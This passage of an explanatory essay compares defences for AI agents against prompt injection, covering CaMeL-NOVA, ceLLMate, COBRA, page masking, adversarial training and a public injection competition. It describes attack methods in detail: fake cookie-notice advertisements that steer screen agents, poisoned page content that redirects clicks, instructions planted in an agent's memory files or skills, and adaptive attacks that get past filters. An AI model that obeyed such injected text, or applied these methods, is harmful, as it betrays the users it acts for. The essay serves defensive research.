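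These results show that models can use good evidence when they have it, but Schlichtkrull wrote that evidence himself for each document. An agent would have to find its own evidence, and the best automated fact-checkers he cites correctly judged only 60% to 65% of real-world claims. The test also contained only misleading documents, so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly.

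Some tasks allow better checks than searching for contrary evidence. A bug-fixing agent can try to reproduce the reported fault before it changes any code, and a payment agent can compare an invoice with the user's own order. If no such check is available, the designer has to limit what the agent can do with a false value.

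## Do these designs work for agents that operate a screen?

Many applications offer no typed tools, so some agents operate them as a person would. The harness gives the model a screenshot, sometimes with a text list of the elements on the screen, and the model replies with a mouse or keyboard action. One small set of actions works with almost any program, but the harness can no longer determine a call's effect from the call alone.

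### A click has no fixed meaning

The desktop agents in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) act through commands such as `click(x, y)`, `dragTo(x, y)`, `scroll` and `press`. Suppose the calendar assistant worked this way. The call `click(640, 410)` might open the "Budget review" entry, accept the invitation or delete another meeting, depending on what is on the screen. The call is the same in all three cases and fits the tool's schema each time.

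A policy on clicks is therefore almost useless. Meng, Feng and colleagues point out in *ceLLMate* (2025) that it makes no sense to allow clicks at one point on the screen and forbid them elsewhere, because what lies at that point changes with the website, its state and the screen's resolution. Blocking a single action doesn't help much either. When the researchers stopped an agent from navigating directly to Hacker News, it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result. People write policies about emails and payments, but the harness has to enforce them on much lower-level actions, a mismatch that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls a semantic gap.

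Some harnesses number the elements on a page so that the model can click an element by its number instead of choosing a point on the screen. This makes clicks more accurate, but the number doesn't show what the element does. *Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) gives the example of a shopping site, where the same kind of call might complete a purchase, reply to a stranger's review or open an advertisement.

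Another problem is that the screen can change between the screenshot and the tap, so the tap can land on something that wasn't in the screenshot. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which presents attacks on Android phone agents, notes that these agents assume the screen stays the same during that interval.

### Planning without seeing the screen

CaMeL's planner can write its whole program in advance because typed tools such as `send_email` have known effects. On a screen, the program would also depend on whether the browser is open, where the search box is and whether a notice is covering the page.

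Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to screens in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, published in January 2026. Their system, CaMeL-NOVA, has a planner that never sees the screen. It writes a program with a branch for each situation it can foresee, and most parts of the program repeat three steps:

1. **Observe.** The program asks a quarantined vision model to describe the screen.
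2. **Verify.** A quarantined model compares the description with a prediction, such as "a calendar is open in the browser", and answers whether they match.
3. **Act.** The interpreter takes the branch written for that answer. The branch might ask the vision model for the coordinates of a button and then click there.

The planner never receives the answers, so the agent keeps CaMeL's control-flow integrity. However, the program has to be much longer than a program for typed tools. The table shows averages per plan. OSWorld is a benchmark of desktop tasks in programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice and GIMP.

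| | CaMeL on AgentDojo | CaMeL on OSWorld, generic prompt | CaMeL-NOVA on OSWorld |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |

About half the steps in a CaMeL-NOVA plan are fallbacks that never run. They are still worth writing because the agent solved 35 of 60 tasks within three attempts using CaMeL-NOVA's prompt, but only 11 using the generic one.

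On AgentDojo, 79.4% of the branch conditions used only values inside the program, such as a counter, compared with 9.4% for CaMeL-NOVA. The rest of CaMeL-NOVA's conditions depended on what the agent saw or on whether an earlier action had worked, so a false observation can affect many more of its branches.

### What "57% of the performance" means

Foerster and colleagues report that CaMeL-NOVA keeps up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld. They tested it on the 109 tasks that an undefended Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved in a single attempt of at most 15 steps. With CaMeL-NOVA, the same model solved 62 of them (56.9%), but it had five attempts at each.

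This measure is called pass@k, the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k independent attempts. If every attempt succeeded with the same probability p, it would be

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

CaMeL-NOVA solved 31 of the 109 tasks (about 28%) on the first attempt. If every attempt at every task had an independent 28% chance of success, it would solve about 81% of the tasks within five attempts. The actual figure is much lower because some tasks are hard for this design regardless of the number of attempts.

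For most real tasks, I would take the first-attempt figure of 28% as a better guide than pass@5. Pass@5 is the right measure if something can recognise the successful attempt and undo the others. A benchmark can do this because it checks each result and starts again from a fresh copy of the computer, but a user can't undo a wrong email that the agent has already sent.

The same caution applies to the reported gain of up to 19% for small models. The open model UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored 24.4% alone and 29.0% with CaMeL-NOVA, but it had one attempt alone and three with CaMeL-NOVA. Of the 339 tasks the benchmark can check automatically, it solved 60 alone and 51 on its first attempt with CaMeL-NOVA.

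### Sending the agent down a planned branch

Many websites show a notice asking visitors to accept cookies, and an agent often has to dismiss it before using the page. So the planner writes a branch that looks for the notice and clicks the button to accept. An attacker can buy an advertisement and make it look like a cookie notice. If the vision model mistakes the advertisement for a real notice, it returns the advertisement's coordinates, and the agent's click opens the attacker's website.

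This is branch steering. The agent keeps its control-flow integrity because the planner wrote the step that clicks on the advertisement, but it loses its data-flow integrity because the user never authorised a visit to the attacker's website.

Foerster and colleagues tried to detect the fake notices with additional models. One compared the vision model's answer with the page's underlying structure, and another checked the answer against the screenshot. In tests with slightly different versions of the attack, the first flagged 6 of 10 fake notices and the second flagged 5. The first also raised false alarms on 4 of 17 ordinary tasks and the second on 3, mostly because they misclassified genuine cookie notices as fake.

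The harm an attacker can do depends on the steps already in the plan. One false answer is enough to send the agent to another website. To steal money, the attacker needs a plan that already includes a transfer and has to falsify at least two answers consistently, such as the locations of the recipient field and the confirm button. The user also has to be logged in. Leaking data requires a plan that both reads and sends data.

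The agent can take the correct branch and still do the wrong thing. In *Secure-CUA*, Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026) attacked Foerster and colleagues' design on a task that required upvoting a particular forum post. The program correctly requested the location of the upvote button. Malicious content on the page made the vision model return the location of a different post's downvote button, and the agent clicked it in 4 of 5 runs. Choudhary and colleagues call this a failure of grounding integrity, where grounding means turning an intended action into a position on the screen.

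### Checking web requests instead of clicks

The two votes looked alike to the agent, since each was a click at some coordinates. They are easier to tell apart by the HTTP requests they trigger. To change anything on a website, the browser normally sends the site's server one of these requests, which contains an address, a method such as GET or POST, and often some named values. Meng and colleagues built ceLLMate, a browser extension that checks these requests rather than the clicks. For example, a POST request to a certain address on GitLab, a site for managing code, is always a request to add a login key to the account, whichever button triggered it.

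It works as follows:

1. The website's developers publish an agent sitemap, which lists the site's requests and what each one does, along with policies such as "allow a purchase up to a maximum amount".
2. A language model reads the user's task, but no web pages, and chooses the narrowest policies that allow it. The user confirms the choice.
3. The extension compares every outgoing request with these policies and blocks any request they don't allow.

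This limits the agent's ambient authority, which would otherwise cover everything the user's logged-in accounts allow.

To test the enforcement, Meng and colleagues wrote scripts that carried out 12 attacks on GitLab directly, as if an attacker already had full control of the agent. The extension blocked all 12, including attempts to delete projects and steal access tokens. It slowed page navigation by 7% to 15%, depending on the size of the sitemap.

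The choice of policy is less certain because it depends on a model. Three models chose the right set of policies for at least 94% of tasks. But in the 32 shopping tasks that also needed a value, such as a spending limit, they got both the policies and the values right 81% to 97% of the time.

Even a correct policy can leave gaps. A limit of $50 per order allows two orders of $49, so ceLLMate can also count requests. It can't prevent misuse of a permitted action, such as posting a harmful comment when the user asked for a comment. It also doesn't cover WebSockets, which many sites use for live updates.

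ceLLMate's policy also stays the same for the whole task. If a user says, "Buy this lamp if it costs at most $50, otherwise add it to my wish list," the policy has to permit both actions from the start, although only one should happen.

### Giving each branch its own limits

Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, combine the two ideas in a system called COBRA. It uses a branching plan like CaMeL-NOVA's, attaches limits to each branch, and enforces them on web requests and MCP calls. The lamp task would go like this:

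1. The planner reads the user's request and any sitemaps and tool descriptions the user has approved. COBRA pins these descriptions with a hash. If the request lacks an important value, such as a delivery address, the planner asks the user for it.
2. The planner writes a program with one branch for buying the lamp and another for the wish list.
3. Ordinary code finds the branches in the program. The planner then states which websites, requests, tools and values each branch may use. It might allow the first branch to place an order with a price of at most $50, and the second only to add an item to the wish list.
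4. COBRA fixes the program and its limits, and the agent starts to read. A quarantined vision model reports the price, which has to be a number.
5. The interpreter uses the price to choose a branch and switches on that branch's limits, along with those of any branches around it. When the agent leaves the branch, its permissions end.
6. Proxies, programs that sit between the agent and the outside services, check every web request and MCP call against the current limits and block those that don't fit.

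Suppose an attacker makes the vision model return $40 for a lamp that costs $80. The interpreter then takes the branch that buys the lamp, but if the order request has a price field, the proxy finds $80 there and blocks the order.

To test the design, Zingrillo and colleagues built STEER-Bench, a benchmark released in October 2026 with 101 tasks ranging from bank transfers to changes in medical doses. Some of its attacks change one value in an otherwise correct request, while others send a valid action to the wrong destination. Existing agents could run 74 of the attack configurations. Attacks succeeded in 67 of these (90.5%) against an ordinary ReAct agent and in 65 (87.8%) against CaMeL-NOVA. A fixed plan made almost no difference, as one would expect, because these attacks mostly work through actions the plan already contains. The rates may be higher than they would be for current agents,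 since both systems read the screen with UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model.

COBRA blocked the attack in all 199 configurations of the full benchmark. It kept 97% of benign utility, wrongly blocking a legitimate action in 4 of 138 runs without an attack. The benchmark has nine groups of attacks, each targeting one of COBRA's protections. When Zingrillo and colleagues switched off the targeted protection for each group, 174 of the 199 attacks (87.4%) succeeded. This is good evidence that the attacks can work and that each protection helps stop them. But the same researchers designed the benchmark around COBRA's protections, so blocking every attack in it provides less evidence about attacks they did not think of.

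They also tried COBRA on four benchmarks from other researchers, where it blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks.

| Benchmark | Kind of attack | Cases | Blocked |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| OS-Harm | Injections on a desktop | 51 | 51 |
| WASP | Injections on websites | 21 | 19 |
| MCPTox | Poisoned MCP tools | 1,223 | 1,210 |
| MCPSecBench | Various attacks on MCP | 17 | 9 |

The total is weak evidence about screen agents, because 93% of the cases come from MCPTox, which tests tool descriptions. CaMeL-NOVA also blocked all 51 attacks in OS-Harm. The most useful result for screen agents comes from WASP, where Zingrillo and colleagues compared COBRA with and without sitemaps. Without a sitemap, COBRA can only restrict which websites the agent contacts, so it stopped the five attacks that involved another website but none of the 14 that misused the website the agent was already using. With sitemaps, it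 blocked all 19. The remaining two attacks changed only the meaning of a comment the agent was allowed to post.

### What COBRA cannot check

COBRA doesn't verify that a branch condition is true. If an attacker makes a $40 lamp appear to cost $80, the agent adds it to the wish list, and every request stays within that branch's limits. COBRA also doesn't count repeated requests, so an agent might place a permitted order twice.

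A proxy can only check values that appear in a request. At some shops, the checkout request contains only an item number and the server works out the price, so COBRA has to rely on the price on the screen. A proxy also can't detect a malicious MCP server that receives a correct call and does something harmful with it, which accounts for the 13 attacks COBRA missed in MCPTox.

Other actions send no web request. A desktop email program usually sends mail through a different protocol, and a word processor writes to the disk. The fixed plan still limits which of these actions the agent attempts, but nothing checks their arguments before they take effect.

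All of this also depends on the planner turning the user's intention into the right limits. Zingrillo and colleagues wrote the correct limits by hand for 30 test cases and compared them with the planner's. In 28 cases, the planner's limits gave the right decision every time. In one of the other two, they blocked something the user had authorised, and in the other they allowed something the user had not.

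When a request was missing important information, the planner asked the user for it in 20 of 22 cases. In a follow-up test of 11 tasks without an attack, COBRA completed 10 when the user typed the missing value. When the user instead told it to use the value on file, it stopped every time without finishing the task. Stopping is safe, but it would annoy users who keep an address on file to avoid typing it.

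COBRA also makes strong models less capable. On 361 desktop tasks with up to five attempts each, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0% as an ordinary agent and 38.8% when it filled both roles in COBRA. Completion fell most in spreadsheets, from 74% to 30%, but rose from 61% to 78% in the code editor VS Code. The drop probably comes from planning without seeing the screen, because a planner can't foresee everything it might find in a spreadsheet. These runs restricted only which websites the agent could contact, so they don't show the full effect of sitemaps on performance.

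### Hiding only the untrusted parts of the page

A planner can be allowed to see part of the page. On a shopping page, the shop wrote the menus and buttons, and only the reviews and advertisements come from strangers. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) replace the strangers' content with boxes carrying labels such as "review". The planner sees the rest of the page and can adapt at every step. If it needs information from the hidden content, it requests an answer of a fixed type, such as a date or a choice from a list, from a quarantined model.

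On ten websites built for the test, this preserved the agent's usefulness and multiplied the cost by 1.05 to 1.84. None of the attacks from a strengthened version of WASP succeeded. An attacker can still cause a false answer. For example, if the agent has to find the critical issue in a list, a malicious issue can make the quarantined model label it critical, and the agent then acts on the wrong issue.

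Choudhary and colleagues' system, Secure-CUA, also masks the page, and adds a small fixed program for each action:

1. The planner looks at the masked page and writes a program that chooses the next action. The program states which questions to ask about the hidden content and how the answers may be used.
2. An isolated model answers the questions. Any text it returns stays in an opaque variable.
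3. A separate model finds the target on the masked page, so a misleading advertisement can't redirect the click.
4. The harness inserts the hidden text, if the action needs it, and performs the action.

Choudhary and colleagues tested this on 400 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of realistic websites, using three models and five runs per task. Secure-CUA completed 53.55% of the runs, compared with 55.12% for an undefended agent and 13.17% for their test version of Foerster and colleagues' design. The blind planner kept about a quarter of the undefended agent's performance, close to CaMeL-NOVA's 28% on its first attempt at OSWorld. Letting the planner see the trusted parts of the page recovered nearly all the loss, but the agent took about three times as long as an undefended one.

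These runs contained no attacks, so the security claim depends on the design, especially on labels that correctly mark text written by strangers. Choudhary and colleagues wrote their labels by hand. Nikolić and colleagues needed 15 to 30 labelling rules per website, and also tried having a model infer them from the page's structure with all the text removed. The model missed no untrusted groups of elements on Reddit, but it missed 5.8% on Booking.com and 8.5% on GitLab. When a group is missed, the planner sees text that an attacker may have written.

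Prismata needs no labels from the website. For each button, a model judges whether the task requires it, seeing only the button's own text and the elements that contain it, so an instruction in a review elsewhere on the page can't influence the decision. The harness disables the buttons the model judges unnecessary and removes untrusted text where it can. Villa and Tan report that this reduced the attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7%, while task completion without attacks fell from 29.9% to 26.6%. Fake reviews can still influence which product the agent buys.

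### Replacing the click

*Web Agents Should Use Typed Actions Instead of Click-Based Browsing* (Jiang, Xi and colleagues, 2026) argues that websites should offer agents typed functions with documented behaviour. A harness could then check a purchase's item and price as it checks any other tool call, and much of the machinery for interpreting clicks would be unnecessary.

This would be the cleanest solution, but it depends on website owners. Meng and colleagues expect the change to be slow, noting that most websites took about two decades to adopt TLS, the encryption behind secure web addresses. Some owners also have a reason to refuse, because they earn money from advertisements that people see and agents ignore. Zingrillo and colleagues wrote a program that explores a website and drafts the missing sitemap. Its drafts covered every operation needed for 18 of 25 web tasks, but someone would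 still have to review them and update them whenever the site changed.

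## Does the interface still matter as models learn to resist injection?

Restricting an agent's interface usually makes the agent somewhat less useful. Designers accept this mainly because a model may obey instructions it finds in a document. If training could prevent that, an agent could keep its broad tools, read anything and change its plan along the way. Models have improved enough since 2024 to make training a serious alternative to restricting the interface.

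### The case for relying on training

To train a model against injection, a developer plants malicious instructions in practice tasks and rewards the model for ignoring them and doing what the user asked. When a new attack succeeds, the developer can add it to the next round of training. OpenAI took this approach with the agent in its Atlas browser, giving it an "adversarially trained" model and developing a "rapid response loop" for finding and fixing flaws, according to ITPro. Developers can also put safeguards around the model, such as classifiers that look for injections in what the agent reads.

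Recent models do very well on the older benchmarks. Shi and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 39.9% on AgentDojo for an undefended GPT-4o agent. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *AutoRedClaw* that neither GPT-5.4 nor Claude Sonnet 4.5 exceeded 1% on AgentDojo or AgentDyn. That is about as low as many of the restrictive designs achieved, even though these models kept all their tools.

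System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, also describe steady progress. Anthropic says Claude Mythos 5 achieved the best result so far on an injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model to date on an external injection benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says that model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test reported, although it was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

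The picture is more mixed once the attacker gets many attempts. The website Superalign relays these results from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, in which an automated attacker called Shade wrote the injections:

| Setting | Extra safeguards | Attempts allowed | Attack success |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Coding with terminal tools | Off | 200 | 0% |
| Coding with terminal tools | On | 200 | 0% |
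| Operating a screen | Off | 1 | 17.8% |
| Operating a screen | Off | 200 | 78.6% |
| Operating a screen | On | 200 | 57.1% |

The coding result is the best evidence for relying on training, because the model could read the malicious text and never followed it. But the same model was easy to attack when it operated a screen. The safeguards there reduced the attack success rate after 200 attempts by only about a quarter.

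A later coding test was probably harder. In its review of the Claude Fable 5 system card, the company Digital Applied (2026) reports that adaptive attacks with 200 attempts per scenario succeeded 0.41% of the time against that model and 2.09% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8. The risk to a user depends on whether 0.41% is the share of attempts that succeeded or the share of scenarios. If each attempt had an independent 0.41% chance of success, an attacker with 200 attempts would succeed at least once about 56% of the time.

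### What a public competition found

Developers usually run the tests reported in their own system cards. Gray Swan opened its test to the public, in a competition held with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart CAISI and several AI developers. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues reported the results in March 2026 in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

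The competition had 41 scenarios: 18 with agents that call tools, 15 with coding agents and 8 with agents that operate a screen. Each scenario started partway through a conversation, with one gap for the attacker's text. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls part of a marketing email. The attacker tries to make the assistant mark a message about an important deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

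To succeed, an attack normally had to cause the harm and hide it, because users tend to read only an agent's final reply. Ordinary code checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model graded the reply for signs of the attack. Thirty-two scenarios used both checks. Seven used only the action check, so attacks there didn't have to be hidden, and two used only the reply check.

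Attacks succeeded in 4.82% of attempts on tool-calling agents, 3.13% on screen agents and 2.51% on coding agents. These differences are weak evidence about the interface, because each setting had its own tasks and attacker goals. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios, which they built from real transcripts, may have looked more like the models' safety training. Three of the models couldn't process images, so they were not tested in the screen scenarios.

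Success rates varied more between models than between interfaces. Attacks succeeded most often overall against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%) and least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%). Both models were more vulnerable on screens than with tools, at 16.2% against 8.9% for Gemini and 1.1% against 0.6% for Opus. General ability explained little of the difference between models. Kimi K2 scored about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro on a hard science test, but attacks on it succeeded only 4.8% of the time. How a developer trains a model therefore seems to matter a great deal, and more capable models aren't automatically more resistant.

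Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability within a single turn. Participants saw the whole conversation before writing their attack, and they knew exactly which call to trigger and with which arguments. A real attacker usually has to guess what the user asked for, which tools the agent has and which email to tamper with.

However, the bound concerns what the attacker knows, and a persistent attacker's chance of eventually succeeding can be much higher than the success rate per attempt. That rate includes early experiments that participants never submitted for judging. About 13% of the attacks they submitted succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 withstood 99.5% of attempts, but participants still achieved 13 of the 37 goals in the main rounds against it at least once, and all 37 against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

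The models in the competition date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. When the researchers replayed a sample of 2,679 successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Replaying old attacks is an easier test than having people write new ones.

### How adaptive attacks get past training and filters

The competition's participants carried out adaptive attacks by hand. An adaptive attacker writes an injection, tests it against the defended agent and uses the result to write a better one. Automated attacks follow the same process but differ in the feedback they use. Some use the model's weights to calculate which changes to the text would help. Others only observe how the agent responds, then have a language model rewrite the text or combine the most promising versions.

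A model trained to resist injection has learned from examples, so an attacker looks for wording unlike those examples. A filter makes this harder because the text must look harmless to the filter and still persuade the agent. But many harmless documents contain requests, so a filter that blocked every request would make the agent useless. Adaptive attacks broke most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested in 2025, and in 2026 even AutoDojo's much weaker attacker got some injections past the PIGuard filter.

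The competition included one model trained specifically to resist injection, Meta's SecAlign-70B, which was trained to prefer answers that follow the user's request over answers that follow injected instructions. It was still among the open-weight models that Dziemian and colleagues found generally less robust than the Claude and GPT families. Training against injection doesn't necessarily make a model safer than one with better overall training.

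Attacks that succeed on one model can also work on others. In the replayed sample, the attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B succeeded on Opus. One template, which told the model that it was inside a simulation with its own control panel, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. An attacker who finds such a template can use it on many people before developers respond.

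Attackers can adapt to a structural limit too, but they can't get past it just by rewording an injection. They have to find a different kind of weakness, such as a bug in the harness, an argument the policy doesn't restrict, or a false observation that leads the agent into a harmful branch.

### The same model in different harnesses

Injection attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded at most 1% of the time on AgentDojo and 1.0% of the time in the competition, but more than 60% of the time in some of the tests by Li and colleagues.

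These tests involved personal assistants such as OpenClaw, which keep files of memories and standing instructions between sessions. The researchers divided the attack into two stages. In the planting stage, a web page, email or other file had to make the agent write a malicious instruction into one of its own files or install a malicious skill, a reusable set of instructions. In the triggering stage, the malicious instruction was already in place, and the researchers tested whether it caused harm during a later task. The table shows the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in six harnesses, with 150 cases per stage.

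| Harness | Planting: attack success | Planting: tasks completed | Triggering: attack success | Triggering: tasks completed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenClaw | 62.0% | 76.0% | 69.3% | 81.3% |
| Nanobot | 56.7% | 73.3% | 62.0% | 72.0% |
| NemoClaw | 60.0% | 76.0% | 68.0% | 71.3% |
| ZeroClaw | 18.7% | 75.3% | 30.0% | 64.0% |
| Claude Code | 26.7% | 56.7% | 21.7% | 50.0% |
| SeClaw | 6.0% | 50.0% | 12.0% | 57.3% |

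In the planting stage, ZeroClaw cut the attack success rate by more than two-thirds compared with OpenClaw and completed almost as many tasks. SeClaw was safer still but failed half the tasks. NemoClaw was also designed for security, but with this model it did little better than OpenClaw.

The model mattered as well. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, attacks on ZeroClaw succeeded 63.3% of the time in the planting stage, more than three times the rate with Claude Sonnet 4.5. So a harness that protects one model well may not protect another.

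Li and colleagues kept an attack only if it had already worked on OpenClaw running DeepSeek V4 Pro, which makes OpenClaw look worse than it should. If two harnesses are equally vulnerable but to different attacks, a test made up of attacks that worked on the first will make the second look safer. This probably doesn't fully explain OpenClaw's worse results, since Nanobot had the same advantage and still did almost as badly.

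Even without this problem, the results wouldn't show which part of a harness made the difference, because the researchers ran each one with its default settings, and the harnesses differ in their tools, prompts, file layouts and security checks. The comparison shows that a model's resistance to injection depends on the software around it, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the action interface. InjecAgent's comparison of ReAct with function calling had a similar weakness.

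### Does a later injection do less harm?

In a smaller experiment, Rashidi kept the model and the tasks the same and changed only which tool result carried the injection. GPT-4o-mini attempted 20 tasks for each position. The attack success rate fell from 60% when the first result was malicious to 0% for the fourth and fifth, which might suggest that an agent becomes harder to distract once it is well into its work. Rashidi's breakdown of the runs supports a simpler explanation:

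| Result with the injection | Finished before reaching it | Reached it but resisted | Attack succeeded |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Second | 13 | 3 | 4 |
| Third | 13 | 5 | 2 |
| Fourth | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Fifth | 19 | 1 | 0 |

Every task needed at most three tools, so the agent had no reason to make a fourth or fifth call, and most of the later injections failed because the agent never read them. Among the runs that did reach the injection, the attack succeeded in 12 of 18 (67%) for the first result, 4 of 7 (57%) for the second, 2 of 7 (29%) for the third, and none of the 5 for the last two. The decline may be real, but the numbers are too small to establish it. Even zero successes in the full 20 runs are statistically compatible with a true rate of up to 16%.

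Rashidi suggests cleaning only the first tool result, because 12 of the 18 successful attacks came through it. An attacker could then target the second result instead. In tasks that involved finding a file and then reading it, injections in the second result already succeeded in three of four runs.

The same experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5 produced no successful attacks at any position. Better training probably explains part of this. But when the first result was malicious, the model made no tool calls in 9 of the 20 runs, so it never saw the injection and couldn't report what was in the calendar.

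### What a fair test would look like

None of these comparisons changes only the interface. A fairer test could use the calendar assistant and go like this:

1. Choose one model, a set of user tasks and a set of attacker goals before trying any of them on any interface. This avoids the selection problem in *AutoRedClaw*.
2. Connect the same simulated mailbox and calendar to several interfaces, such as a shell, broad typed tools, narrow tools with argument checks, and a fixed plan with a quarantined model. Spend the same effort on tuning the prompt for each.
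3. Let the attacker write to the same places in every version, such as a calendar entry's description. Tell the attacker how each interface works, and allow the same number of attempts to develop a separate attack on it.
4. Judge the attack by what happened to the mailbox, the calendar and the information the user received. A goal such as "call the inbox search" would be impossible by design under some interfaces, and would miss attacks that do the same harm another way.
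5. Report the tasks completed with and without an attack, the cost, and the number of approvals the user had to give.
6. Repeat everything with a model that has stronger training against injection.

The attacker's goals should include harm that a restrictive interface doesn't prevent, such as adding a false meeting to the email to John Doe. Otherwise the test would be biased toward the restrictive interface.

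The last step would answer the question most directly. If the stronger model resists almost every attack through the shell, a restrictive interface adds little protection against those attacks. If attackers still succeed through the shell but fail against the fixed plan, the interface still matters. The difference between the interfaces might remain for one kind of harm and disappear for another, so each attacker goal needs a separate result.

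A comparison of interfaces can't strictly isolate the effect of the design, because a model may have seen thousands of ordinary tool calls in training and very few programs for a quarantined model. This difference in familiarity could affect both the model's usefulness and its security. Testing several models, or giving one model equal practice with each interface, would help separate the effect of familiarity from that of the design.

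The test would also need far more than 20 runs per condition. Rashidi calculates that about 28 per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 25%. By the same formula, distinguishing 10% from 5% takes about 430 per condition. Even that would be too few for the very low rates in recent system cards. If none of 300 independent attempts succeeds, the true rate could still be about 1%.

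### Are layers of imperfect defences enough?

One position is that developers can combine several defences and accept that each will sometimes fail. The model resists most injections, a filter catches some of the rest, a monitor checks for suspicious actions, and the developer fixes whatever gets through. Banks handle card fraud similarly. This approach keeps agents useful for work that nobody can plan in advance, whereas CaMeL completed none of the tasks in AgentDyn. A well-trained model might also detect things that a structural limit would miss, such as a planted sentence in a hotel review.

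The mathematics of this approach looks very favourable if the layers fail independently. Three layers that each miss 5% of attacks would together miss

0.05³ = 0.000125,

or one attack in 8,000. But an attacker keeps searching for text that gets past all of them, and wording that fools one language model often fools another. If the same 5% of attacks fool every layer, three layers are no better than one. The screen results for Claude Opus 4.6 show how large the problem can be, since attacks still succeeded 57.1% of the time with the extra safeguards on.

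The opposing position is that only structural limits can give a guarantee. Testing a trained model covers only the attacks someone tried, while a fixed plan rules out extra calls whatever the attacker writes. A guarantee matters more as agents spread. If a million people each receive one malicious email and 0.5% of the attacks succeed, 5,000 people are affected. Because some attacks worked on many models, Dziemian and colleagues argue that developers need system-level and architectural defences as well as training. A limit in the harness also stays in place when the developer switches to a new model, which may be more or less resistant.

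These guarantees depend on correct policies, labels and harness code, and an agent may still produce a false summary without violating any of the guarantees.

The structural position is right that no current training method guarantees resistance to injection, and the layered position is right that many useful agents can't work under the strictest limits. Which matters more depends on the worst action the agent can take. A small chance of failure may be acceptable if the agent can only draft a summary for a user who knows the subject, but if it can transfer money or delete records, even one successful attack may be too many, and the attacker may get hundreds of attempts.

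Better training reduces how often an agent gets hijacked, but the damage from each hijacking still depends on what the harness allows. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 was better at resisting some injections, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* still advised companies to have application code check every tool call against the user's authorisation. It also advised them to require a person's approval for payments, data exports and destructive operations.
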